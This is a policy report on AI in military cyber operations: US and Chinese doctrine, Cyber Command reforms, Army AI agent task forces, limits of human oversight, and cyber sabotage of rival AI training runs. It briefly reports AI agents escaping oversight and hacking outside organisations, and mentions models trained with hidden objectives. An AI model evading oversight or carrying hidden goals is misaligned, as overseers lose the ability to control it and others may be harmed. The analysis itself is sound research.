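# AI-enabled cyber operations as a state military capacity, and the risk to rivals' AI training

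## What military cyber operations are and where AI enters them

A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, defend or disrupt computer systems. The US military has had cyber units since the late 1990s, and China and Russia also have cyber forces. These forces have started to use artificial intelligence (AI). An operation is AI-enabled when machine-learning models, which are programs that learn patterns from data, do some of the work, such as sorting files or choosing the next step without a person's approval.

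AI development is also a possible target. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time, takes weeks or months of computation. Some strategists discuss using cyber operations to slow or spoil that training in a rival country.

### Espionage, defence and attack

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyberspace Operations* (2018), a public edition of the US military's doctrine, or written principles, for cyber operations. A newer edition dates from December 2022. Defenders work mostly inside their own networks, where they fix weaknesses, hunt for intruders and restore damaged systems. Espionage is part of what the Joint Chiefs call exploitation, which means entering a foreign system quietly to collect information, map the network or hold a position for later use.

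An attack deprives the owner of a working system or accurate information. Degrading a system cuts its function to a percentage of capacity, disrupting it stops it completely for a time, and destroying it stops it beyond repair. An attacker can also manipulate a system by changing its information so that harm appears elsewhere, while the system itself may seem to run normally.

The Joint Chiefs classify a mission only by the commander's purpose, regardless of the tools or unit involved. Under their rule, almost any mission in foreign networks is "offensive" unless it responds to a current or imminent threat, and this includes much quiet preparation. The rest of this report follows the more common, narrower usage, in which an offensive cyber operation aims to disrupt, degrade, alter or destroy another party's systems or data.

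Cyber espionage and cyberattack look alike for most of an operation. *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, from the National Academies, explains that both need a vulnerability, access to it and a payload, and that only the payload differs. It compares the target to a locked file cabinet. The vulnerability is a lock that an intruder can pick, the access is a path to the cabinet, and the payload is what the intruder does once the drawer is open, such as copying, altering or burning the papers.

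Serious attacks also need long preparation inside the target network. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) gives the example of Stuxnet, the malicious code that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. Stuxnet required months if not years of reconnaissance, and it was so closely fitted to Iran's equipment that it would have been useless against North Korea's. The paper also cites some evidence that the intruders behind Ukraine's 2015 blackout began by spying and turned to attack later. Such a change of purpose may leave no trace for the defender to find. Brown (2015) notes that even access gained only for spying may give someone the idea of using it to attack.

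So a defender who finds an intruder has to guess at intent from circumstantial signs. The best-known recent case is Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers whom US agencies found inside American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The group's targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage, so CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, and its partners judged with high confidence in *People's Republic of China Cyber Threat* that it was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis. A US government statement carried by the TSA (2024) described a broader Chinese shift from spying towards such "pre-positioning". The inference about Volt Typhoon is reasonable, though Buchanan and Cunningham caution that the type of target is only a hint of intent. Labels also depend on who is speaking. Schneier, in *Computer Network Exploitation vs. Computer Network Attack*,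 recalled that Americans called Chinese intrusions "cyberattacks" but used much milder words when similar conduct by the US National Security Agency (NSA) came to light.

### Standing forces and the legal change of 2018

On 23 June 2009 the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, ordered the creation of the US military's Cyber Command (CYBERCOM). It absorbed two earlier bodies, one for defence and one for offence, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) *Defense Primer* (2025) on the command. The Defense Department began building a Cyber Mission Force in 2012, and by 2018 the force had 133 teams and about 6,200 people, according to CRS's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026). Cyber Command's head also runs the NSA, which makes some sense because spying and attack have much in common. Buchanan and Cunningham date the start of both American and Chinese cyber capabilities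 to the mid-2000s.

The US military had a cyber force, but the rules on when it could act in secret were unsettled. US law requires the president to approve "covert action" in a written finding and notify the intelligence committees of Congress, but it exempts "traditional military activities", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on cyberspace operations. It was unclear which category a secret military cyber operation belonged to. In the conference report on the U.S. Congress' *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), House and Senate negotiators complained that, outside active war zones, this uncertainty had limited the Pentagon to proposing operations it could carry out openly, from computers traceable to the United States.

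Congress removed the doubt in August 2018 by classifying clandestine military cyber operations as a traditional military activity, in the U.S. Code section *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. The section covers operations short of hostilities and operations in places where there is no fighting. It lists "preparation of the environment", the ambiguous groundwork described above, as a permitted purpose. The defence secretary must brief the congressional defence committees on these operations every quarter.

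The statute did not authorise any particular operation, and its negotiators wrote that they did not expect unnecessary or routine clandestine attacks. In the same year, the first Trump administration also issued a classified memorandum, NSPM-13, which reportedly let the defence secretary approve some operations that had previously needed agreement across several agencies. Otto (2026) reported in *Pentagon cyber chief* that Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian official for cyber policy, still dates the military's present posture to 2018. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of that posture comes from the statute and how much from the memorandum.

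### The stages of an operation, and what AI can speed up

Military writers divide cyber operations into stages in different ways. A common scheme is the Cyber Kill Chain, a seven-step model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. This section needs only five broader stages.

Planners first choose targets by working out which systems an adversary relies on, who runs them and what effect would serve the commander's aim. This work is largely reading and mapping, and models can collect, translate and cross-reference far more material than a team of analysts could. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) lists large-scale gathering of public information among the uses of AI at this stage.

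Attackers next search the target's software and equipment for weaknesses. Models can read and test code faster than people can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, noted that AI has become better at finding vulnerabilities. This also helps defenders, who can repair a flaw if they find it first.

Gaining and keeping access tends to be slow and specific to each network. AI can help write and adapt software and tailor the deceptive messages that trick staff into letting an intruder in. In the last quarter of 2025, the Google Threat Intelligence Group observed hostile actors making productivity gains of this kind, as well as gains in reconnaissance (*GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2026). The May 2026 edition described a move towards "industrial-scale" use.

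Producing the effect may take a fraction of a second once everything is ready. AI could coordinate actions across many machines or adjust them as defenders respond. The Joint Chiefs also require separate authority for missions in foreign networks and careful timing with other operations, and faster software does little to help with either.

The last stage is assessment, or finding out whether the operation worked. This is harder than assessing a bombing because a cyber operation often leaves no physical damage for a satellite to photograph. The National Academies warned that small details of a system's configuration can change the outcome, which makes damage hard to predict and measure. AI models can search network records and intercepted messages for signs of the effect, if the attacker can still collect that data.

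Speeding up one stage of a cyber operation may not shorten the whole operation much. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), which draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, focuses on bottlenecks, the stages attackers find hardest. Suppose reconnaissance takes one week and gaining access takes six months. Cutting reconnaissance to an hour shortens the operation by under four per cent, while halving the time to gain access shortens it by almost half. So the claim in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) that models already support every phase of the kill chain is weaker than it sounds. The paper infers from separate examples at each phase that end-to-end automation is feasible. That may well be right, but an automated operation also has to move from one phase to the next,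 and separate examples don't test that.

### Three degrees of AI use

"AI-enabled" covers very different arrangements, and the useful question is how much a person decides between one step and the next.

In its most limited role, AI assists analysts. A model summarises stolen documents or flags unusual network traffic, and a person reads the result and decides what to do. Mistakes can waste the analyst's time or mislead them, but the model does not act on any systems itself.

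At the middle degree, AI automates individual steps. A person defines a task, such as scanning code for flaws or sorting thousands of alerts, and the software carries it out. People still connect the tasks and decide what to do next.

At the highest degree, an AI agent pursues a goal with little direction. An agent is a model that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools, using the result of each action to choose the next. The MAICA paper is about military versions of such agents. Defenders can use them too, and *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* pairs offensive roles with defensive ones, such as continuous mapping of one's own network and automatic repair.

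Officials rarely distinguish between degrees of AI autonomy. Sutton (2026) urged Congress to support AI "across the range of cyber operations". *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), by the head of Cyber Command, listed uses from collection to manoeuvre. Both descriptions could cover either an analyst's assistant or an autonomous agent.

### What a training run consists of

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights, and together they make up the finished model. During training, the network processes examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors.

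Bengio and colleagues describe AI development in stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, images or other data. Pre-training then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training, which needs less computation, refines the model for use. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A training run is the weeks or months of computation that turn data into a model.

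The chips need electricity and cooling the whole time. Some of the many machines will fail during such a long run, so engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state from which the run can restart. How far a failure sets back the run depends heavily on how recent the last sound checkpoint is.

The developer, usually a private firm but possibly a state, normally owns the weights but often rents its chips from a computing provider. Sabotaging one training run could therefore harm the provider and its other customers, possibly in a third country. Some developers spread training over several data centres, which makes any single site matter less.

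### Stealing a model, and delaying, degrading or destroying its training

Theft means copying a model's weights, or the data and methods behind them. The owner keeps the model and may never notice the theft. Theft strengthens the thief without directly slowing the victim, and in the doctrine's terms it is exploitation. Distillation, a related shortcut, trains a new model on a stronger model's outputs and doesn't require a copy of the weights.

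Sabotage, or deliberate damage to a rival's project, sets the victim back through delay, degradation or destruction, but gives the saboteur no model. Delay means the same model arrives later, for example because the run stops and has to resume from a checkpoint. Degradation means the run finishes but the model is worse or less trustworthy than its makers intended. (The Joint Chiefs use the term differently. They would call a run at half speed "degraded" and count secretly altered training data as manipulation.) Destruction means the work is lost and the owner has to start again, because no usable checkpoint or copy of the weights survives or because the equipment is ruined.

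Destroying a target can amount to delaying its owner. The Joint Chiefs judge destruction against the length of a conflict, since an owner with enough time and resources can rebuild many targets. Similarly, a developer that loses a training run but still has its data, chips and staff can repeat it. The attack then delays the developer by some number of months, which matters only if those months affect the outcome of the rivalry.

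Degradation is the hardest of these to detect from outside, and perhaps from inside too. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but that experts disagree about how serious the threat will become. Some expect tampering with more capable models to be more powerful and harder to detect, while others think ordinary security measures will be enough.

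### What secrecy hides

Much about US military cyber operations is secret. The Joint Chiefs' doctrine has a classified appendix, the Pentagon's 2022 cyber strategy is classified apart from a summary, and NSPM-13 is classified too. Congress defined a clandestine operation as one that the government intends to keep from being apparent or publicly acknowledged. Secrecy also has a practical motive, because using a cyber tool can reveal how it works and ruin it for the next mission. The National Academies' committee wrote that it had no specific information on actual US capabilities and that its references to them were hypothetical.

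The evidence that does become public is partial, and each kind shows something different. Strategies and laws show what a government wants and permits, and budgets show what it pays for, but a funded programme can still fail. Controlled tests measure skill directly, but under conditions that may not match a real network. Bengio and colleagues note that scores can be too high when test questions have leaked into a model's training data, and too low when testers fail to draw out what the model can do. Incident reports cover real operations, but only those that somebody noticed, and they rarely support a confident judgement that AI made the difference. Because these sources measure different things, they can't simply be added together. A large budget and a high test score, for example, don't show that an operation succeeded.

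The role of cyber operations can stay unclear even in a publicly celebrated operation. President Trump attributed power cuts during the US operation to seize Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro to a cyberattack, and Rudd has confirmed in general terms that Cyber Command contributed cyber effects. Experts told Otto's publication, CyberScoop, that cyber operations may have played a part in the outages, but the visible physical attacks could plausibly explain them on their own.

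## What United States strategy and organisation show

American officials now talk about AI as central to military cyber operations. In September 2026 Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, said the department needs to be "an AI-first organization", as Otto reported. A speech is weak evidence, so it helps to settle in advance what would make AI-enabled cyber operations a core function of the US military, meaning one that it performs routinely and would keep performing under a different commander or president. Five things would count:

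- written doctrine on how forces should use AI in cyber operations
- permanent posts, with duties that outlast the people who hold them
- trained units that can use the tools now
- standing authority to act, without a new law for each operation
- use in campaigns, where AI did part of the work in a real operation

Submarine warfare, for comparison, meets all five without argument.

### A roadmap and a personnel reform

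In its 2023 defence law, Congress required a five-year roadmap for AI in the military's cyber work, and the Pentagon and Cyber Command wrote one together. Rudd told senators in April 2026 that the roadmap covers the people, data, organisations and infrastructure needed to supply AI for every kind of cyber mission, along with ways to counter hostile AI. Rudd gave no milestones from it, so outsiders can't tell whether the command is on schedule.

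The largest organisational change is CYBERCOM 2.0, which the defence secretary approved in autumn 2025. It changes how the military recruits, trains and keeps its cyber forces. The armed services supply most of the people, and Cyber Command directs their operations. But the services tend to rotate staff between unrelated jobs, which suits most military careers better than cyber work. A public summary from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, describes a typical case in which a talented operator spends three years in a critical cyber job, has to move to an unrelated one, and leaves for a better-paid post in industry.

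In January, Sutton (2026) set out the planned remedy in *Written Testimony of the Honorable Katherine E. Sutton*. Operators would serve longer tours, return to cyber work repeatedly and specialise. Aptitude tests would match recruits to jobs, bonuses would reward skill, and units would alternate between missions and periods of training and rest. The plan also creates three bodies. A Cyber Talent Management Organization will find and keep staff, an Advanced Cyber Training and Education Center will supply courses at short notice, and a Cyber Innovation Warfare Center will turn new technology into tools and tactics for operators. Sutton oversees 97 tasks under the plan, shared among 17 parts of the department.

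AI has a modest place in CYBERCOM 2.0. Sutton named it as one specialism alongside cloud security and industrial control systems, and said adversaries could use it to automate attacks. The department would need most of the plan even without AI, because job rotation and private-sector salaries were driving skilled people out.

Progress has been uneven. In late April Rudd said the three new bodies were still "under construction". At the same hearing, the chairman, Roger Wicker, said he was "troubled that this effort is not moving fast enough" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command*, 2026). He said that operators were working overtime and that the military was not ready to produce replacements. Sutton replied that the department was starting with pilot projects and quick wins, and wanted to deepen the skills of the existing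 force before enlarging it.

The Pentagon also had trouble with its plan to start Cyber Mastery Incentive Pay, which rewards skill, in October. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’* that troops were bracing for pay cuts days before the launch. The Pentagon then let the services keep their older schemes for a year, giving people time to gain the qualifications for the new one. The Department of War plans to judge CYBERCOM 2.0 by retention, readiness and how quickly new tools reach operators. These measures are sensible, but its public summary contains no starting figures or targets, so outsiders will not be able to check the result.

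### The White House strategy of March 2026

The White House released the main statement of national policy, *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, on 6 March 2026. The strategy has six pillars: shaping adversary behaviour, lighter regulation, federal networks, critical infrastructure, superiority in new technologies, and the workforce.

The White House puts offence in the first pillar of its strategy, where it commits to using "the full suite" of defensive and offensive cyber operations and to defeating adversaries before they break into American networks. It also wants to give private companies incentives to identify and disrupt hostile networks. Elsewhere in the strategy, it reserves the right to respond to cyber threats by means other than cyber operations.

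Most of the material on AI comes under the fifth pillar. The White House promises to secure the data, models and infrastructure behind American AI, specifically including data centres. National cyber defence therefore officially covers the buildings where companies train frontier models, though the text contains nothing specific to training runs and sets no standard of protection for data centres.

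The same pillar includes a commitment to adopt agentic AI "in ways that securely scale network defense and disruption". Using agents for network defence is uncontroversial, but "disruption" is harder to interpret. In the opening pillar the word refers to adversaries' networks, so the sentence seems to endorse offensive agents as well. The word could also mean interrupting intruders who are already inside an American network. The White House did not define it, and one word is weak evidence that the US government has adopted a policy of autonomous attack.

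The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) found that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier government policy. The Pentagon's 2023 strategy already included "defend forward", the practice of confronting hostile hackers close to where they operate. The new strategy differs mostly in its order of priorities, its bluntness about offence and its attention to AI agents.

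### Critics of the strategy, and the officials' answer

The second Trump administration's cyber strategy is seven pages long, compared with 39 for the Biden administration's 2023 strategy and 40 for Trump's 2018 strategy, according to *Trump's Cyber Strategy* by the British think tank BISI. The new strategy assigns no tasks to named agencies, sets no deadlines, and does not name China or Russia.

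The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, considered the lack of detail on implementation the strategy's biggest gap. Its *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* found plenty of "we will" language and very little on the steps that would follow. *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, a collection of expert views from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, reported both praise and criticism of the level of detail. The legal and policy site Just Security pointed out that the 2018 and 2023 strategies each led to a detailed implementation plan with milestones and responsible agencies. On that view, a short strategy is not a problem if a plan follows.

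Officials gave much the same answer, according to BISI, saying that the strategy's brevity was deliberate and that a detailed implementation plan would come later. CSIS reported that much of the plan is classified. This addresses the criticism that the administration had no plan, but the companies and state governments whose help the White House wants can hardly act on the parts they can't read.

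The White House issued an order on cybercrime the day it released the strategy in March. In August the administration moved to let vetted US companies carry out government-approved operations against foreign cybercriminal groups, according to Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*. CSIS had noted in its analysis of the strategy that such private "hack back" was illegal. The strategy's vague line about companies therefore became a policy within about five months, so the complaint about missing detail applies more to the March document than to US policy over the whole year.

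*Trump’s Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran, and the Threats*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank, also questioned whether Cyber Command could support a war and step up separate disruption campaigns at the same time. Officials' later statements support this concern. Rudd told senators in April that the force meets readiness standards but is "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". In September Sutton said that demand for the capabilities available to the president and the defence secretary "far exceeds the supply we have". This shortage is probably the most practical reason for the military's interest in AI, because software can be copied faster than operators can be trained.

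### The April testimony and the missing Pentagon strategy

In *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*, Sutton (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee on 21 April that AI would take over activities in "lower risk areas" and people would move to the specialised work that machines do less well. She also argued that countries which adopt AI first will gain advantages over those that follow quickly, and warned that an adversary could compromise a model at any point from its training data to its deployment. Her only evidence for the first-mover claim, which is the main argument for haste, was reports that hackers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were already using AI. Those reports show that rivals are adopting the technology, but not that a lead of some months would last.

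Sutton told the committee that a new Pentagon cyber strategy and action plan were coming, aimed at building "the most capable, lethal, and agile cyber force in the world". The strategy would have three priorities: integrating cyber operations with the rest of the military, gaining an advantage over adversaries in cyberspace, and reorganising the force. The Record's *New Defense Department cyber strategy imminent, official says* reported that Sutton expected to finish it by the summer. In June Sutton said it would contain a "clear and specific vision" for AI across the cyber force.

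On 2 September Defense One reported that three people familiar with the strategy expected its release early the following week, though two of them said the date could slip. The best public information on the action plan comes from a job posting by the contractor Parsons, which had advertised for someone to support Sutton's office. The posting mentions about nine strategic initiatives and 34 lines of effort but does not describe them.

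No published version of the strategy was known as of early December 2026. Otto's account of Sutton's speech on 22 September, two weeks after the expected date, does not mention a new strategy. The Pentagon may have delayed it or issued it only in classified form. The last known department-wide cyber strategy dates from 2023. In July, Sutton (2026) observed in *Remarks of Katherine Sutton* that military training from two years earlier would have included nothing about frontier AI models. The 2023 strategy is older still and has the same weakness.

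### Task forces, posts and the Army's team of agents

While the strategy was being prepared, the commands made their own arrangements. The Cyber National Mission Force, the part of Cyber Command that defends the country against foreign hackers, has had an AI task force since 2024. A general at Cyber Command's headquarters now leads the wider effort to apply AI to cyber missions. This is in effect the job of a chief AI officer, although Rudd's statement does not use that title. Rudd reported "a growing series of pilot projects" and said many were already having operational effects.

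It is less clear who is in charge overall. At the April hearing the committee's senior Democrat, Jack Reed, wanted to know where the "center of gravity" for Cyber Command's AI work lay, but ran out of time and said the question would follow in writing. Senator Deb Fischer then asked how CYBERCOM 2.0 would help the department adapt to AI, and Sutton answered by talking about training. Defense One's report suggests that under the new strategy Cyber Command would coordinate its AI work with two Pentagon offices, one for information technology and one for data and AI. By law Sutton supervises cyber policy and oversees Cyber Command's people, equipment and readiness, but does not direct its operations. At least four offices therefore have some role in the military's work on AI and cyber operations.

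Army Cyber Command has given the most concrete public account of what its AI agents do. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with a colonel and nearly a dozen staff. The task force began with a few jobs for agents, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst, and by October it had "mapped out" a full Cyber Protection Team of agents. Human Cyber Protection Teams help local staff secure and defend military networks, so the design is for a defensive unit. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said that the agents train in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a working environment, and that some have gone on to work inside the Army's real network.

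"Mapped out" could mean that the task force has built an agent for every job on the team, or only that it has decided what each agent would do. Eubank said the task force had "built those out", which favours the first reading, but gave no number of agents and no exercise results. The Army also plans to buy a larger set of defensive agents from commercial suppliers through a separate project.

The *Washington Examiner* reported that on 4 October 2026 President Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The strategy and testimony described above predate the force and do not indicate whether it will take part in cyber operations. The NSA could link it to Cyber Command, since Rudd heads both, but this is speculation.

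### What officials say about human control

Eubank has been more specific about human control than officials in Washington. "All work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop", the general said in a speech covered by Ceder (2026) in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*. Human operators check what an agent has done and retrain it before it moves to the next task. A governance board inside the command decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised. Eubank compared the agents to new recruits, who start with narrow permissions and earn wider ones. The long-term aim is to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

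The board decides task by task, which is a sensible way to start and much better than declaring a whole system safe. Eubank reported that none of the agents had yet strayed. That matters because AI agents from leading companies have escaped oversight and hacked outside organisations, as Lawrence noted in the article on the Army's agents.

However, "human in the loop" can describe very different amounts of checking. In the strict sense, a person approves each action before it happens. Ceder's account describes a looser arrangement, in which the agents' teams check in with human teams every day. Eubank also said that an agent had finished in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. If that is right, a daily check would cover about three months' worth of one person's work. A reviewer could sample that much output but could hardly examine all of it, and every gain in speed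 makes the problem worse. The comparison with recruits has a similar weakness, since a recruit who misunderstands an instruction does limited damage before a supervisor notices. (The six-month figure is itself hard to assess, because Eubank did not describe the task or say how accurate the agent's work was.)

Eubank's guardrails draw on lessons from both defending and attacking networks, and Ceder reported that the command uses AI for both. Almost all the public detail on supervision comes from the defensive side, where a mistake may shut down one of the Army's own systems. Officials have published no comparable account of who would have to approve an agent's actions in a foreign network, where a mistake could damage a hospital or look like an act of war.

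Sutton said in July that the department was still working out how autonomous cyber defence could protect its systems reliably without "creating new risks inside", and that Congress would have to confront the question of what guardrails AI needs. Even so, Sutton wanted defences to move "from human speed to machine speed", because an operator can no longer spend hours or days working out what an alert means. That speed is difficult to reach if a person must approve each step. The likely compromise is to let agents act alone on minor, reversible measures, such as cutting one computer off from a network, and to keep people in charge of the rest. No official has yet said publicly which measures agents could take alone.

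### Is AI-enabled cyber a core function?

Written doctrine is the weakest of the five criteria. In July Sutton said that AI would require "new doctrine, new force composition, and new tactics", which puts all three in the future. The Cyber Innovation Warfare Center is meant to develop new doctrine and tools, but it was still being set up in April. Classified guidance may well exist, but a military that expects thousands of people to work with agents will eventually need principles it can teach widely, and those are hard to keep entirely secret.

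The United States has permanent posts for cyber operations in general. Congress created Sutton's post by statute, with defined powers over Cyber Command. The AI posts look less permanent. A task force is a temporary body, and nothing in Rudd's statement suggests that a law or regulation fixes the job of the general who leads the AI work. A new commander could quickly reassign that officer.

The Cyber Mission Force has trained teams, but their training in AI is only beginning. Sutton told senators in April that the force's gaps included courses on AI and other new technology. In November the Pentagon made AI a "fundamental requirement" in training its cybersecurity staff, according to *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026). The requirement shows commitment, but it also implies that many staff don't yet have the skill. The following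 week, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, head of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's network, stressed the need for training. He also warned that the department could not move fast enough without a standard network architecture, according to *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026).

Standing authority is the criterion that AI-enabled operations meet most clearly. The 2018 law on clandestine cyber operations still applies, and the Joint Chiefs classify missions regardless of the tools used, so an operation that uses a model doesn't need a new statute. Rudd told senators that the March strategy "affords additional operational latitude". The strategy grants no powers, so the extra latitude presumably comes from orders that are not public or from a more permissive reading of existing ones.

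Rudd reported more than 8,000 cyber missions in 2025, 25 per cent more than in 2024, but did not say how many were offensive or defensive, or how many used AI. Wicker said that planners had built cyber effects into the recent operations in Venezuela and Iran from the start. Both statements cover cyber operations in general, not just those that use AI. The claim about AI pilot projects with operational effects is the only direct evidence that AI is used in operations, and it could refer to anything from faster sorting of alerts to an AI agent working inside a foreign network.

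By these criteria, cyber operations are already a core function of the US military, and AI-enabled cyber operations are on the way to becoming one. AI-enabled operations have legal authority, some posts and probably some operational use, but little public doctrine and few units with proven training. That could change quickly, since the Army went from founding a task force to designing a full team of agents in about six months.

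### Disrupting foreign AI development

The White House strategy, Rudd's April statement and Sutton's statements of January, April and July do not mention using cyber operations to slow another country's AI development. This finding does not extend to other public US documents, such as the National Defense Strategy, the AI Action Plan and the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy.

A few phrases come close to supporting operations against foreign AI laboratories. The White House wants to "frustrate the spread" of foreign AI platforms that censor or mislead their users, but this concerns who adopts finished products, and the nearby passages are about diplomacy and competition. Under its first pillar, it also plans to "erode" adversaries' "capacity and capabilities". In context, those adversaries are people who break into American networks, but an official could try to use the line to justify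 an operation against a foreign AI laboratory, particularly if the laboratory supplied models to hackers.

Rudd told senators that advantage goes to the side that is best at gathering data and building models while "denying similar advantages to adversaries seeking to exploit our systems and data". Because he was describing adversaries who try to exploit American systems, his point was mainly about protecting those systems. Sutton went further in September and described cyber tools that would deny data to an enemy at the start of a physical fight. Such an operation could cripple military AI that depends on the data, but it would target an enemy's forces in wartime, and sabotaging a training run in peacetime would be a much larger step.

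These texts do not threaten to sabotage foreign AI. Because a threat can only deter a rival who knows about it, the omission is fair evidence that the United States had not made such sabotage a declared policy when officials issued them. It is very poor evidence about what planners have prepared in secret, since covert sabotage works best when the target does not expect it, and a public strategy is unlikely to reveal a plan for it.

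## What the documents of China, Britain and other states show

The five criteria applied to the United States (doctrine, permanent posts, trained units, standing authority and use in campaigns) are harder to apply elsewhere, because few governments publish as much. China, the most important case, has a dedicated cyber force, and its military thinkers treat AI as central to future war, but few official texts connect the two.

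### China's Cyberspace Force

On 19 April 2024 China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), dissolved its Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and communications units, and replaced it with separate forces for space, cyber operations and information networks. A defence ministry spokesman said that day that the PLA now had four services and four smaller "arms", according to CNA, an American research organisation.

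The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, identifies the Cyberspace Force as the Strategic Support Force's old Network Systems Department under a new name, and places it one step below the services and the regional theatre commands. The reform removed a layer of command, so the force now answers directly to the Central Military Commission, China's highest military body.

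*The Cyberspace Force* (Costello, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of the force, drawn from thousands of recruitment notices, procurement documents, academic papers and news reports. Five regional bases, headquartered in Nanjing, Guangzhou, Chengdu, Shenyang and Beijing, collect intelligence for the theatre commands. A separate Cyberspace Operations Base in Beijing handles cyberattacks for the whole country, as well as electronic warfare, psychological warfare and research. Its researchers look for software vulnerabilities and ways to break encryption. One of its institutes developed the Sunway chips used in a record-breaking Chinese supercomputer.

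Costello thinks this consolidation, which began years before 2024, probably made Chinese military hackers more skilled and disciplined. Earlier units each kept their own tools and had a reputation for "smash and grab" theft and moonlighting. But the reforms broadly coincided with a 2015 agreement between the American and Chinese presidents on restraint in cyber operations, so it is hard to tell how much of the change the reorganisation caused. Costello's account does not involve AI.

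The defence ministry's own description is short. Its spokesman, Wu Qian, said the force was important for "promptly detecting and countering network intrusions" and for protecting national sovereignty in cyberspace, as Jiang (2024) reported in *Developing Cyberspace Force crucial for network protection*. Wu did not mention attack, AI or the force's headquarters for offence. Costello's evidence is firmer on addresses and unit numbers than on duties. For the Operations Base's duties, the article cites a 2020 page from Beijing Normal University.

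### "Intelligentized" warfare

"Intelligentized warfare" is the usual translation of *zhinenghua zhanzheng*, the last of three stages into which Chinese theorists divide modern war. Mechanised war, the first stage, depended on engines and firepower, and "informatized" war depends on sensors and networks. In intelligentized war, AI helps forces observe, decide and act faster than the enemy. Some PLA writing describes this as a shift from wars with people "in the loop" to wars with data in the loop, where the first contest is over control of data.

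Chinese and foreign texts differ on how close intelligent warfare is. In its public 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government described it as "on the horizon". In 2020, China's National Defense University published a new edition of its textbook *Science of Military Strategy*. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, reads that edition as a decisive turn in doctrine that made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict.

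That reading relies heavily on *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook that is good evidence of what senior officers learn but is not binding on any unit. The PLA issued binding guidance on joint operations in the same year and kept the text secret. If rules exist for using AI models in cyber operations, they are more likely to be in documents like that.

Articles in military journals are more open, though they give only their authors' views. Tong and Huang (2024), in *Offensive and defensive operations and future trends of intelligent warfare*, called for China to build intelligent combat forces faster, along with systems for intelligent attack and defence. They also discussed the balance between machine intelligence and human work. Their article is about war in general and contains little about networks in particular.

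Foreign summaries can also differ greatly from the Chinese originals. A Japanese army paper published by Japan's Ministry of Defense presents direct control of the enemy's will as the core of intelligentized warfare. Its source for that claim is a 2021 American magazine article that summarised Chinese thinkers. The claim may accurately describe the views of some theorists, but it does not establish what the PLA has adopted. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, was more cautious. It described the Chinese military as opaque about its AI strategy and examined the debate among PLA writers instead. A foreign analyst who quotes only one side of that debate can make it look like settled policy.

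### Chinese texts on AI in network attack and defence

The clearest Chinese argument for AI in cyber operations comes from civilians. Fang Binxing, a computer scientist best known for work on China's internet censorship system, and three colleagues published *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Attacks* in an engineering journal (Fang, Shi and colleagues, 2021). They warned of automated attacks that overwhelm online services, realistic deception of staff and more precisely targeted malicious code. They expected later attacks to adapt to their surroundings, cooperate without central direction and improve themselves.

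Fang and colleagues advised China to build "peer capability", the ability to match an opponent, by strengthening its systems for both attack and defence. They also wanted institutions to share security data and test the technology against live opposition, to make it practical sooner. They presented all this as a response to a threat. It remains advice from scholars, and it predates today's AI agents.

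Chinese writers often discuss AI in cyber operations by describing what the United States does. In December 2025 the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2025) described US Cyber Command's five-year AI roadmap. According to the article, the roadmap covers more than 100 tasks and requires AI to close 75 per cent of routine security alerts automatically by 2027, with a miss rate of no more than 0.3 per cent. The article said this meant that people would review only 300 of 100,000 daily alerts, but closing 75 per cent would leave 25,000. It seems to confuse the share of threats that the software may miss with the share of alerts that people must check.

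The article also links the roadmap, dated September 2024, to an alleged NSA attack on China's national time service, although China's security ministry dated the first intrusions to 2022. So the article is a poor source on the roadmap, whose targets the Pentagon has not made public. It is better evidence that Chinese state media portray the United States as already building AI into cyberattacks while leaving the final decision to human operators.

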